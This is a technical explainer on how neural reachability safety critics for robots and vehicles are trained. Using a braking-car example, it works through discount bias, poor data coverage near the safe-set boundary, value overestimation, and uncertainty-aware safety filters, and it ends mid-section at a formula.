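# State coverage near the zero level set when training reachability safety critics

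## What is a reachability safety critic, and what does its zero level set decide?

A reachability safety critic is a neural network that estimates, for each state of a controlled system, whether the system can still avoid failure and by how much. Engineers use such critics to supervise robots and vehicles, with a supervisor taking over from the task controller when the critic's output falls to zero. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which some control can keep a system safe indefinitely. The classical method works on a grid over the state space, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six dimensions. Learned critics can handle more, and *Bridging hamilton-jacobi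 safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) reports learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. However, a grid solver works through every cell, while a network is accurate only where training has made it accurate.

### The value and its recursion

The designer first defines a failure set, the states that the system must never enter, such as collisions. A safety margin ℓ(x) assigns each state x a number that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it, typically the distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin describes only the present, so a car one metre from a wall has a margin of one metre whether it is parked or moving at 100 km/h.

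The safety value looks ahead:

V(x) = max over policies π of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x_t)

Follow a policy from x for ever and note the lowest margin along the way, then pick the policy for which that lowest margin is highest. If even the best policy yields a negative number, failure is unavoidable. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and its complement is the backward reachable tube of the failure set. Between them runs the zero level set, where V(x) = 0. (For a system exposed to wind or an opponent, the definition also takes the worst case over disturbances. The examples here have none.)

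The lowest margin of a whole future is either the margin now or the lowest margin of everything after now, whichever is smaller. That gives a recursion, in which f(x,u) is the next state after action u:

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x,u))}

### A car braking for a wall

Take a car at distance d metres from a wall, approaching at v metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at most 2 m/s². Its margin is d, and the failure set is d < 0, beyond the face of the wall. Full braking stops the car after v/2 seconds and v²/4 metres, and no policy does better, so for v ≥ 0

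V(d, v) = d − v²/4

With 20 control steps a second, the recursion also gives a value of 1 for a car at d = 5 and v = 4. One step of full braking takes the car to d = 4.8025 and v = 3.9, where the value is 4.8025 − 3.8025 = 1. One step of coasting takes it to d = 4.8 at the same speed, where the value is 0.8. The recursion returns the better action's value, 1, because it is less than the present margin of 5.

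With speed on the horizontal axis and distance on the vertical axis, the zero level set is half a parabola that starts at the origin and passes through 1 m at 2 m/s, 4 m at 4 m/s and 9 m at 6 m/s. The safe set is everything on or above the curve, and the failure set lies below the horizontal axis. In the region between the axis and the curve, the car has not hit anything and its margin is still positive, but a crash is already certain. Without this region, the margin alone would be enough to identify the safe set, and no critic would be needed.

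### What a safety filter does with the sign

A safety filter lets the task controller act while the critic's value is positive and otherwise switches to a fallback policy, a controller trained to keep the value as high as possible. In practice, filters usually switch at a small positive threshold and check the state that the proposed action would lead to. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) calls this type of control law least-restrictive because it intervenes only when the safety guarantees require it or confidence in them falls.

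Such a filter uses very little of what the critic computes. Suppose the critic's output is 0.2 too high. At d = 20 and v = 4, the true value is 16 and the output is 16.2, so the error doesn't change what the filter does. At d = 3.9 and v = 4, the true value is −0.1 and the output is +0.1, so the filter leaves the task controller in charge even though full braking would already come too late. This is a false safe state. An error of the same size in the other direction would create a false unsafe state, and the filter would brake slightly early.

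Accuracy matters most in the boundary band, the states whose value lies within a small distance of zero. A car coasting at 4 m/s loses 0.2 in value in a single control step. A car that starts full braking too late, at a negative value V, hits the wall at 2√(−V) m/s, so braking from V = −0.2 ends in an impact at 0.9 m/s.

All this assumes a filter that switches between policies. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that switching near the boundary makes interventions jittery when the task policy keeps pushing towards it. The value function can instead serve as a control barrier function, a constraint that limits how fast the value may fall. The size and slope of the critic's output then also matter deeper inside the safe set, though the zero level set still marks the limit beyond which the system can't be rescued.

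### Why the recursion needs a discount

Reinforcement learning solves recursions by starting with a guess for V, then repeatedly computing the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. With the recursion above, this can fail even on perfect data. Suppose the first guess is −5 at every state, and consider a car parked 3 m from the wall. The right-hand side is min{3, −5} = −5, so the estimate stays at −5 after every update, although the true value is 3. The guess that every state is doomed solves the equation, and so do others. This is possible because the update is not a contraction, meaning that it need not shrink the distance between two guesses.

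Fisac and colleagues brought a modified equation into reinforcement learning to repair this. In the discounted safety Bellman equation a discount factor γ, below one, mixes in some of the present margin:

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x,u))}

For the parked car with γ = 0.99, the guess of −5 becomes 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (−5) = −4.92. Each update closes one hundredth of the gap to 3, which is now the only solution. More generally, if two guesses differ by at most δ anywhere, taking the best action and the minimum with a fixed margin cannot make them differ by more than δ, and multiplying by γ shrinks the difference to at most γδ. The update is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, and iteration converges to it from any bounded start. Convergence can be slow, since 37 per cent of the original gap remains after 100 updates at γ = 0.99, and it is slower still with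 γ closer to one.

Rao and colleagues prove the contraction for a fixed policy. This is often the more realistic case, because a critic trained together with a fallback policy estimates the value of that policy rather than the best one. The fallback policy's safe set lies inside the true safe set. For example, if the fallback policy brakes the car at only 1 m/s², its value is d − v²/2, and it needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, while the best policy would need only 4 m.

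### Discount bias

The discount ensures convergence by changing the value function being computed. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current margin counts.

Apply that to the car at d = 3.9 and v = 4, whose true value is −0.1. Full braking lasts 2 seconds, or 40 steps, and the margin at step k is (2 − 0.05k)² − 0.1. Afterwards it stays at −0.1, if the simulation lets the car come to rest just past the face of the wall. Because the margin only falls, the minimum in the equation always selects the later term, and the discounted value is a weighted average of all the margins:

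V_γ = −0.1 + 0.01 × Σ 0.99^k (2 − 0.05k)², summed over k = 0 to 39, ≈ −0.1 + 0.504 ≈ +0.40

An episode survives all 40 steps with probability 0.99^40, about 0.67. A third of the weight therefore falls on margins from before the car has stopped, when it was still comfortably far from the wall. A critic with perfect data and a perfect fit would rate a doomed car as safe with 40 cm to spare. The same calculation at other speeds shows where the discounted value crosses zero:

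| Speed | True boundary | Boundary at γ = 0.99 | Boundary at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.93 m | 0.99 m |
| 4 m/s | 4.00 m | 3.50 m | 3.95 m |
| 6 m/s | 9.00 m | 7.40 m | 8.82 m |

If a filter brakes only when the discounted value reaches zero, a car moving at 4 m/s starts braking 3.50 m from the wall and hits it at 1.4 m/s. The shift grows quickly with speed because a faster car needs more steps to stop. It also depends on the control rate because γ applies per step, so 0.99 is a far heavier discount at 100 steps a second.

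Discounting can make unsafe states look safe, but not the reverse. The true V never exceeds ℓ, so substituting it into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ)ℓ + γV, which is at least V. Further updates preserve this inequality, so the discounted safe set contains the true safe set, usually with a rim of unsafe states wrongly classified as safe. Hsu and colleagues contrast this with their reach-avoid equation, which also requires the system to reach a target. That equation errs on the cautious side for every γ, a guarantee that the safety-only equation lacks.

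*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discount as ad hoc because it does not derive from an objective defined on whole trajectories. The criticism has some merit. Under the episode-ending interpretation, we would expect the value to be an average of the lowest margins reached before each possible ending, but the equation takes the lower of the present margin and an average. The two are equal for the braking car but can differ for a trajectory whose margin falls and then recovers.

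The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, so that convergence is fast early and the bias is small late. Hsu and colleagues raise it all the way to 1. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 in its discounted baseline. A final value of 0.99 would leave the braking car with the full half-metre error shown in the table. The paper's own method replaces the one-step target with the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, so that one parameter ensures contraction and another controls accuracy.

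El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. This doesn't change the margin's sign, so the boundary stays in place. They prove this for reaching a target, describe the avoidance case as analogous, and leave open whether training converges with a neural network. Over an unlimited horizon, however, the shrinking factor reduces the value of every safe state to exactly zero, so a network has to distinguish zero from slightly negative values.

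### Coverage error

Even without discount bias, the learned level set could be in the wrong place, because the equation has to hold at every state but the network is corrected only at the states in its data. Coverage means how densely those data fill a region of states, or of states and actions. Hsu and colleagues' convergence proof for table-based learning assumes unlimited exploration, with starting states and exploratory actions drawn so that no state or action is left out. The contraction ensures that the equation has only one solution, but finding it still requires data. If no training run contained a car at 4 m/s and 4 m from the wall, the critic's output there is extrapolated from other states, and raising γ to 0.9999 will not make up for the missing data.

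In their deep-learning experiments on the reach-avoid problem, the trained networks sometimes predicted success where the learned policy then failed, with false-success rates of 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two versions of a simple steered car. Discounting cannot explain those errors, because in this problem it can only make the predictions too cautious. Poor coverage might explain them, but an imperfect fit or a weak policy would produce them too. The diagnosis was more specific in a pursuit game between two cars, where one unintuitive manoeuvre by the defender led to a combination of positions that training had rarely visited, and the network's value there was inaccurate.

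Discount bias has a known direction and, for a system as simple as the car, a known size. But coverage error can have either sign and can change between regions of the state space, so finding it takes separate measurements.

### Two ways of training

How badly coverage can fail depends on how the training states are chosen. In reinforcement learning from trajectories, the system runs under some policy, in simulation or in reality, and each step yields a record of the state, action, margin and next state. Training moves the critic's output at the recorded state towards the right-hand side of the discounted equation. This has the major advantage of needing no model of the dynamics, but the data contain only states that the policies reached from the episodes' starting states.

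Solvers of the other type choose their states freely. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time counterpart of the recursion:

min{ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u ∇V · F(x,u)} = 0

Here F(x,u) is the rate at which the state changes, ∇V is the slope of the value in each state variable, and V equals ℓ at the final time. As Hsu and colleagues describe such methods, the solver samples random points in state space and time, computes the residual (how much the network violates the equation at each point), and adjusts the network to reduce it. Correct values spread backwards from the final time.

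The braking car shows why this is convenient. Over a long horizon ∂V/∂t vanishes, and for V = d − v²/4 under full braking the remaining term is −v + (v/2) × 2 = 0, as it should be. A wrong candidate, d − v²/5, corresponds to brakes 25 per cent stronger than the real ones, and the term becomes −v + (2v/5) × 2 = −0.2v. At 4 m/s the residual is −0.8, and the solver can compute it at d = 4, or anywhere else, without driving data from there.

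However, the solver needs the dynamics, usually in a form where the control enters linearly. A small residual also does not guarantee a correct value. El-Hajj and colleagues note that satisfying the equation locally does not by itself characterise the solution globally.

The type of equation a method trains on does not determine which states it can use. El-Hajj and colleagues train on a discounted recursion, yet they draw their states directly, in one experiment half from a uniform distribution and half from a Gaussian, and compute each target by rolling a known model forward for a tenth of a second. This requires being able to start the system in any state. A simulator often allows that, but a physical car has to be driven to a state such as 4 m/s at four metres from a wall.

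## Why do training data rarely cover the boundary of the safe set?

If training can start the car in any state, drawing states evenly over the whole range covers the boundary well enough with two state variables, but not in larger systems.

### A thin band and a large surface

If states are drawn uniformly from the box with d between 0 and 10 m and v between 0 and 5 m/s, about 2 per cent of them fall in the boundary band, where |V| < 0.1. At each speed the band spans 0.2 m of distance, centred on the stopping distance v²/4, so its area is about 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 50 for the box. A million draws therefore put roughly 20,000 states in the band.

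For the car that is plenty. With more state variables the band's share of the volume may stay near 2 per cent, but the samples in it have to spread over far more ground, because the boundary of an n-dimensional safe set is an (n−1)-dimensional surface. Suppose we cut each axis of that surface into ten cells:

| State variables | Cells on the boundary | Band samples per cell, from a million draws |
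|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| 13 | 10¹² | 0.00000002 |

Thirteen variables are not exotic. A quadrotor needs that many if four numbers describe its orientation and three each its position, velocity and rotation.

The cell count is a worst case, since a network interpolates between cells, and a few well-placed points would determine the car's parabola. In larger systems, networks must rely mostly on interpolation. Ganai and colleagues list learned reachability methods with lidar-based states of 76 and 112 dimensions, for which no data set could put a sample in every cell. Interpolation is least reliable where the boundary has a corner, for instance where the best manoeuvre changes from swerving left to swerving right.

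The experiments by Hsu and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their two six-dimensional problems, a lunar lander and a pursuit game between two cars, used a replay buffer of 50,000 transitions, half the number of boundary cells in the table. The false-success rates were 20 and 23.3 per cent, roughly three times those for the steered cars, which have three state variables. The tasks also differ in other ways, so dimension is only one possible explanation. Their network also made errors near the boundary in a two-dimensional problem after 12 million updates, and a poor fit is a more likely cause of those errors than a shortage of samples.

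### Trajectories leave the band quickly

A system that has to drive to its training states has a harder time than even sampling suggests. Let the car brake at u m/s², with u between 0 and 2. Its distance to the wall shrinks at rate v and its speed at rate u, so V = d − v²/4 changes at the rate

dV/dt = −v + (v/2)u = −v(1 − u/2)

No available u makes this positive. Full braking holds V constant and anything less lowers it. For a car that enters the band at 4 m/s, the time until it drops out at the bottom depends heavily on the brakes:

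| Deceleration | Time in the band | Control steps at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coasting) | 0.05 s | 1 |
| 1 m/s² | 0.10 s | 2 |
| 1.8 m/s² | 0.57 s | 11 |
| 2 m/s² (full braking) | 2 s, until the car stops | 40 |

A crash at 4 m/s without braking thus leaves about one boundary state in the data, however long the drive before it.

The same holds for other systems. The undiscounted recursion implies that wherever the current margin exceeds the value, the best action keeps the value constant and no action raises it. Near the boundary, the value is close to zero and the margin is usually well above zero, so this is true along nearly all of the boundary except where it touches the failure set. Once a system's value drops into the band, it therefore keeps dropping until it is below the band, unless the controller is almost perfect.

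A car 4.1 m from the wall at 4 m/s, where V = 0.1, can stop in time only if its deceleration, averaged over the distance, is at least 4²/(2 × 4.1) = 1.95 m/s², or 98 per cent of the brakes' maximum. A policy that picks a new random deceleration between 0 and 2 m/s² at every step achieves this with a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Real training uses less randomness than that. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the share of random actions starts at 95 per cent and falls to 5 per cent. If the car's learned policy braked perfectly but 5 per cent of its actions were still random, only 13 per cent of its 40-step stops would contain no random actions.

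### Covering states is not enough

The car is exactly on the boundary when it is 4 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. Let Q(x,u) be the value of taking action u for one step and then acting as safely as possible. Coasting gives Q = −0.20, braking at 1 m/s² gives −0.10, and full braking gives 0. Only the value for full braking shows that the state is safe. A critic trained on a thousand recorded visits in which the car coasted would learn the value of coasting very accurately but would have to extrapolate the value of braking.

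So the data have to cover states and actions together, because near the boundary it is the near-optimal actions that reveal whether a state is safe. The recursion can combine data from different episodes, with one supplying full braking at 4 m/s, another at 3.9 m/s, and so on down to rest, so no single episode has to contain the whole stop. But each transition needs data, because an error at any of them passes back to all the states before it.

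Critics that learn from recorded transitions need data that cover actions as well as states. A solver such as DeepReach only has to cover the states, because it computes the best action from the dynamics.

Some observed failures may be due to actions missing from the training data. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) pairs a goal-seeking policy with a pre-trained safety policy on a cart that balances a pole. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst led to more than 25. In the setting analysed most closely, every mistake happened after control had switched to the safety policy too late. The paper takes this as a sign that the safety policy had trained little on those states and actions. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the timing of the failures, and a safety policy that had seen those states often but learned them badly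 would have failed at the same moments.

### Better policies produce less boundary data

As the fallback policy improves during training, it collects less data near the boundary. Early in training, it crashes the car often, and each crash takes the car through the band, if only for a step or two. A perfect fallback policy holds the value constant. If the car starts 7 m from the wall at 4 m/s, where V = 3, the policy stops it 3 m short of the wall, and the car never visits a state with a value below 3. Once the policy is perfect, boundary data come only from episodes that start in the band.

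Suppose, as a rough example, that the buffer holds 50,000 transitions in episodes of 100 steps, all starting well above the band. If half of the 500 episodes fail and each failure leaves one or two states in the band, the buffer holds 250 to 500 boundary transitions. Once the failure rate falls to 1 per cent, a buffer filled at that rate holds five to ten.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) describe this drift for walking robots in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. As the policy improves, unsafe events become rare and most of the training data are safe samples. The critic then overfits to the current stage of training and loses the failure modes it learned earlier, so they store safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers. Their critic is a classifier that predicts whether the robot will stay up over a fixed number of steps,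 and it learns from recorded outcomes instead of a Bellman equation. But the drift comes from the policy, so it should also affect critics trained with a Bellman equation.

The buffer's limited size makes the loss permanent. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) pointed out that new samples constantly replace old ones, so a network easily forgets the few unsafe ones. In Hsu and colleagues' six-dimensional problems, training ran for 4 to 5 million updates. If each update added one new transition, a common schedule, the buffer's 50,000 entries would have been replaced 80 to 100 times, and the crashes from the first few hundred thousand steps would have been overwritten long before training ended.

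*Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains its safety critic on a smaller buffer of recent experience, because keeping the data close to the current policy seemed to give better estimates of the failure probability. This reason for discarding old data is stronger when the critic learns from labels such as "fell within the next second", which describe the policy that collected them and may become false as the policy improves. The transitions in a reachability critic's Bellman updates record only a state, an action, a margin and the next state, which stay true whatever the policy does later. An old crash therefore remains valid evidence, and the only argument for discarding it is that the network has limited capacity, which should go to states the policy still visits. That argument is weak near the boundary, because a safety filter relies on the critic most when the system enters states it doesn't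 normally visit.

An active safety filter has a similar effect by design. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a task policy guides data collection while a filter replaces its unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones, and the region that the system may explore grows as the learned policy improves. The aim is to train with no safety violations at all, which is clearly right on hardware, but it leaves the data with nothing from the far side of the boundary. When the filter relies on the critic being trained, whether the data can correct an error depends on the error's sign. Where the critic's output is too high, the filter lets the system in and the data soon reveal the error, possibly through a crash, but where the output is too low, the filter keeps the system out and prevents it from collecting the data that would correct the error.

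Weak policies can get stuck in much the same way. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the set of starting conditions known to be survivable grows only when the policy survives new ones. A weak policy fails on most new conditions, so the known set stays small, and training only on that set gives the policy little chance to improve on the harder conditions.

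### Episodes that end at the crash

Many simulators end an episode when the system enters the failure set, and a real robot often has to stop there too. The data then don't show how far the system would have gone into the failure set from a state where failure is unavoidable. For example, when the car is 3.5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, its true value is −0.5, because under full braking it would come to rest half a metre beyond the face of the wall if nothing stopped it. If the episode ends at the first step with a negative margin, step 26, the lowest recorded margin is −0.01.

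Without discounting, ending the episode at the wall would change the size of the value but not its sign. Discounting with γ = 0.99 makes the error worse. The discounted value of this state is almost exactly zero when the simulation runs until the car is at rest, as the table of boundaries in the previous section shows, but +0.36 when the episode ends at the wall and the last margin stands in for everything after it. The missing half-metre had been offsetting the comfortable margins from the start of the manoeuvre, so cutting it off increases the discount bias and pushes the learned boundary further into the unsafe region.

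In simulation, it is easy to continue an episode after a failure. Hsu and colleagues let their point particle pass through obstacles in one experiment and ended the episode only when it left the outer square. A designer can also assign a large negative value to the final state, but then how far the learned value falls below zero depends on that choice instead of the physics.

### A buffer that lacks the task's actions

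So far the missing actions have been those of a good fallback policy. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, studied the opposite gap. Their filter doesn't just switch between two policies. At every step it looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that still passes a safety test:

Q(z,a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, π_safe(z)) − ε)

Here z is the state, π_safe is the fallback policy, ε is a small allowance for learning error, and α, which is less than one, sets how fast the value may fall. The critic must evaluate the fallback action for the right-hand side and any action the task policy might propose for the left-hand side. On the real robot, the filter could evaluate 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds.

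The usual training procedure fills the buffer by running the fallback policy. In the main hardware task, a robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A cautious fallback policy might never grasp the bag, so the buffer would hold almost no examples of dragging or lifting it. The critic would have good estimates of how far the fallback policy can stay from a spill, but poor estimates for the movements that the filter has to assess.

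The remedy is to fill half of the 100,000-transition buffer with the task policy's behaviour. Training takes place inside a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a state z and predicts how z changes with each action. Each imagined episode starts from a randomly chosen stored observation and lasts eight steps, because the model's predictions get worse over longer spans. The task policy supplies the actions with probability one half, and the fallback policy supplies them otherwise.

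To test the effect of the mixture, Nakamura and colleagues trained a second critic without task episodes and kept the rest of the method. The robot started out holding the closed end of the bag and followed a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets without a filter. With the mixed-data critic, the filter removed the unsafe part of the movement and slid the bag along the table. With the second critic, the arm moved erratically and spilled in 20 per cent of trials. If the ten trajectories plotted for each method are all the trials, that means two spills, which is decent evidence that something had gone wrong but too few to estimate a rate reliably.

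The paper's larger numbers do not measure the effect of mixing, because the full method also trains a smoother safety margin. In a second hardware test, over three starting configurations with 20 trials each, the share of safe and successful lifts rose from 38 per cent with a switching filter to 80 per cent with the full method. Without the smoothing, it was 38 per cent again, and the robot stalled in the remaining trials. The switching filter also used a critic trained on mixed data, at least in the fixed-lift test. In a simulated steering task, the full method's corrections to the task policy's actions were 45 per cent smaller than the switching filter's, but only 13 per cent smaller without the smoothing. Better coverage of task actions seems to have been necessary for sensible filtering of the arm, but it was not enough to complete the task.

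The way training targets are computed confounds even the cleaner comparison. For a task episode, the buffer stores the task policy's next action with each transition, and the training target uses that action. The critic therefore learns what happens if the task policy continues, whereas the safety value assumes that the safest behaviour follows. If the task policy is unsafe, this lowers the critic's estimates and makes them more cautious. The critic trained without task episodes had neither the extra coverage nor this downward bias, so the absence of either could have contributed to its spills.

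The mixture also covers the boundary only where the task policy approaches it. Nakamura and colleagues trained their task policy on demonstrations of good and bad grasps, so its episodes included spills. A task policy trained only on careful demonstrations would have added many safe task actions but hardly any near the boundary.

### A small average loss can hide a wrong boundary

The loss is the squared error averaged over the buffer, so it weights each state by how often it occurs there. Errors at the rarely sampled boundary therefore add little to the loss, although giving them more weight would compensate for some of the missing coverage.

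Two critics for the braking car can be compared by their mean squared error against the true value on evenly drawn states. The first is exact everywhere except in the band, where its output is 0.2 too high, so its error is 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008. The second is 0.03 too high everywhere, so its error is 0.03² = 0.0009. The first critic has a slightly lower error, but it rates every unsafe state in the band as safe, while the second misclassifies only states whose true values are between −0.03 and 0. On a buffer with ten boundary transitions among 50,000, the first critic's loss would fall to 0.000008, but its boundary would be just as wrong.

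So and colleagues describe the same mismatch for policies. Safe control seeks the largest set of states from which the system stays safe, whereas reinforcement learning maximises an average over a distribution the user picks. A policy can score well on that average and still fail in rare states where a better policy would have kept the system safe.

Training on a uniform distribution does not remove the mismatch, because some states need more training than others. In So and colleagues' driving example, a policy that trains equally often in all kinds of weather learns more slowly on ice than on dry roads because staying safe on ice is harder. They analyse the effect in a toy chain of H states, where one action moves to the next state and the other ends the episode in failure. A policy that chooses at random reaches the end with probability (1/2)^(H−1), which is one in 512 for ten states and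 about one in 550 billion for 40. The estimated direction of improvement also gets noisier as the chain grows. When a policy trains equally on several chains of different lengths, it learns the longest most slowly. The braking car is a similar chain near its boundary, where it needs 20 correct steps in a row at 2 m/s and 60 at 6 m/s.

Safety is about the worst case, but training on the worst case instead of the average also fails if the range of conditions includes one that nobody could survive, such as an extreme snowstorm at high speed. Every policy then has the same worst-case score, and training has nothing to improve. Training should consider the worst case only among survivable conditions. The method of So et al. estimates this set while training the policy, because identifying it in advance would require knowing the boundary that training is supposed to find.

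## Why does a critic call unvisited states safe?

At unvisited states, the critic's output depends on how the network extrapolates from the values it has learned elsewhere. The extrapolated values are often too high, and the maximum in the Bellman equation makes the overestimation worse.

### Positive values spread into empty regions

Most of a critic's training targets are positive. If we draw states for the braking car evenly from the box used earlier, with d up to 10 m and v up to 5 m/s, 79 per cent of them have a positive true value. The share is even higher in data from a competent policy. A smooth function fitted to mostly positive values usually stays positive for some distance beyond the data.

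Suppose the data for cars 3 m from the wall only include speeds from 0 to 2 m/s. The true value, 3 − v²/4, falls from 3 to 2 over that range, and the best-fitting straight line is about 3.17 − 0.5v. At 4 m/s the line gives +1.17, while the true value is −1. The line stays positive up to 6.3 m/s, although a crash is certain above 3.5 m/s. It is a reasonable approximation of a network here because networks with ReLU units, which are common, tend to continue in straight lines far from their data.

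Extrapolating in a straight line can overestimate or underestimate the value, depending on how the value curves. In this case the error is optimistic because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the value curves downwards and a straight continuation lies above it. When a car drives past a post, its distance to the post curves upwards along the way, so a straight continuation lies too low.

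The target in the discounted safety Bellman equation never exceeds the margin ℓ(x), because it mixes ℓ(x) with a minimum that is at most ℓ(x). This cap forces the target below zero inside the failure set. But ℓ(x) is positive everywhere outside the failure set, including the region where a crash is already certain. At 3 m and 4 m/s, the cap allows any value up to 3, so it can't correct a wrongly positive value.

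### The maximum selects overestimates

Consider a visited state with a margin of 0.6 and two available actions. One leads to a visited state whose value of −0.2 the critic has learned correctly. The other leads to an unvisited state whose true value is −0.5, but the network's output there is +0.4. With γ = 0.99, the target should be

0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × min{0.6, −0.2} = −0.192

The maximum over actions picks the +0.4 instead, and training uses

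0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × min{0.6, 0.4} = +0.402

The system will fail from this state whatever action it takes, yet training now pushes the state's value up to +0.402. The error has spread from a state without data to one that the data cover well. It also affects earlier states. If the state one step earlier has a margin of 0.8 and no better option than moving to this one, its target becomes +0.406 instead of −0.182. The error shrinks by only 1 per cent per step, so 60 per cent of it can remain 50 steps back.

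An equally large error in the other direction would have done no harm. If the network had output −1.4 at the unvisited state, the maximum would have been −0.2. Because of this asymmetry, even unbiased errors make the maximum too high on average. If ten actions all have a true value of −0.2 and the critic's errors are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of the ten estimates averages +0.11.

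The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same mechanism in ordinary Q-learning, where the maximum selects an overestimated action missing from the data and later updates spread the error to earlier states. Reachability critics are subject to the same error. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which fits a critic to recorded extreme driving, avoids optimising directly over all actions because of this optimistic bias.

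With continuous actions, the fallback policy does the maximising, because training adjusts it towards the action with the highest critic output. An imperfect search reduces the overestimation slightly, because it can miss the highest output but never exceed it. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower output. This removes much of the error on which they differ, but both may extrapolate positive values from the same data into the same unvisited region.

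### When overestimates correct themselves

A critic's errors need not all be optimistic if the policy gathers its own data. In the example, the policy goes to the unvisited state because the critic values it at +0.4. The system fails, the failure enters the buffer, and training on it lowers the estimate to −0.5. Now suppose that the unvisited state's true value is +0.5 and the network's output is −0.4. The policy takes the other action, which looks better at −0.2, and fails although it had a safe option. Unless a random action leads to the unvisited state, no data correct the underestimate. A policy that explores freely should therefore correct some of the critic's overestimates but leave many of its underestimates in place.

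Results in *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) are consistent with this. Li, Kim and Herbert trained policies online for simulated quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft, and the reachability-based methods they compared with their own tended to be more conservative. They attribute this to the type of policy rather than the critic, because the compared methods' policies concentrate on one group of similar actions and can settle on a poor option when the safe actions form several separate groups. The experiments don't distinguish that explanation from uncorrected underestimates.

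Self-correction is also weakest near the zero level set, where a safety filter most depends on it. The fallback policy maximises the critic's output, so it moves towards an overestimated state only if that state's output exceeds those of the alternatives. If a car's true value is 3, the policy will choose actions that keep the value near 3, and won't steer towards a boundary state with an output of +0.1 instead of −0.1. Large overestimates deep in the unsafe region can therefore disappear while small ones remain along the zero level set, until a task policy, a random action or a chosen starting state brings the system there.

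Restricting the starting states can prevent training from correcting even large errors. If every episode starts at 2 m/s or less and the fallback policy only brakes, the car never reaches 4 m/s, and the output of +1.17 calculated above can remain however long training runs. An active filter has the same effect if it uses a separate, more cautious rule instead of the critic, because it keeps the system out of the overestimated states.

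When the data set is fixed, the critic's errors don't lead to new data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measured the effect on a critic for a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer around a circular obstacle. The data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories, which never entered the true unsafe set, and 50 random ones. The critic trained inside a world model learned from these data. Compared with the correct answer from a grid solver, it rated 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe.

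A world model can also make the critic too optimistic, because the next state in the training target is itself a prediction. In one illustration, the training data never showed the car entering a rectangular failure region. When an imagined sequence of actions drove the car into the region, the model's next images showed it back at a safe position elsewhere. A critic trained on such sequences would learn that driving into the region is harmless, even if it made no extrapolation error of its own.

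### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

The simplest pessimistic response is to raise the threshold at which the filter intervenes. Li and colleagues analyse how a bounded critic error affects decisions based on the critic's sign. If the error never exceeds some bound, setting the threshold to that bound prevents false safe states. In the two-action example, the network is 0.9 too high at the unvisited state, so the threshold would have to be 0.9 everywhere. For the braking car, raising it this way would discard 11 per cent of the safe set in the box, much of it where the critic is accurate. The designer also has to know the largest error in regions without data.

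UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, applies the pessimism only where the world model is on unfamiliar ground. It trains several small networks (ten for the car, five for the robot arm), each of which predicts a probability distribution for the next state after a given action. The uncertainty score u is their disagreement:

u = entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the individual distributions

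The score u measures a lack of knowledge rather than randomness in the system. If all the networks output the same broad distribution, they have learned how noisy the outcome is, the two terms are equal, and u is zero. If their distributions are equally narrow and far apart, u approaches the logarithm of the number of networks, about 2.3 for ten.

A threshold ε then separates familiar from unfamiliar transitions. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error guarantees from held-out data. For the car, they held out 500 trajectories and found the score that 95 per cent of the steps in each trajectory stay below. They sorted these 500 scores and used the 476th as ε. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95 per cent chance of having at least 95 per cent of its steps classed as familiar. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee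 that an unfamiliar transition will score above ε.

The method then changes the safety margin:

ℓ̃(z,u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

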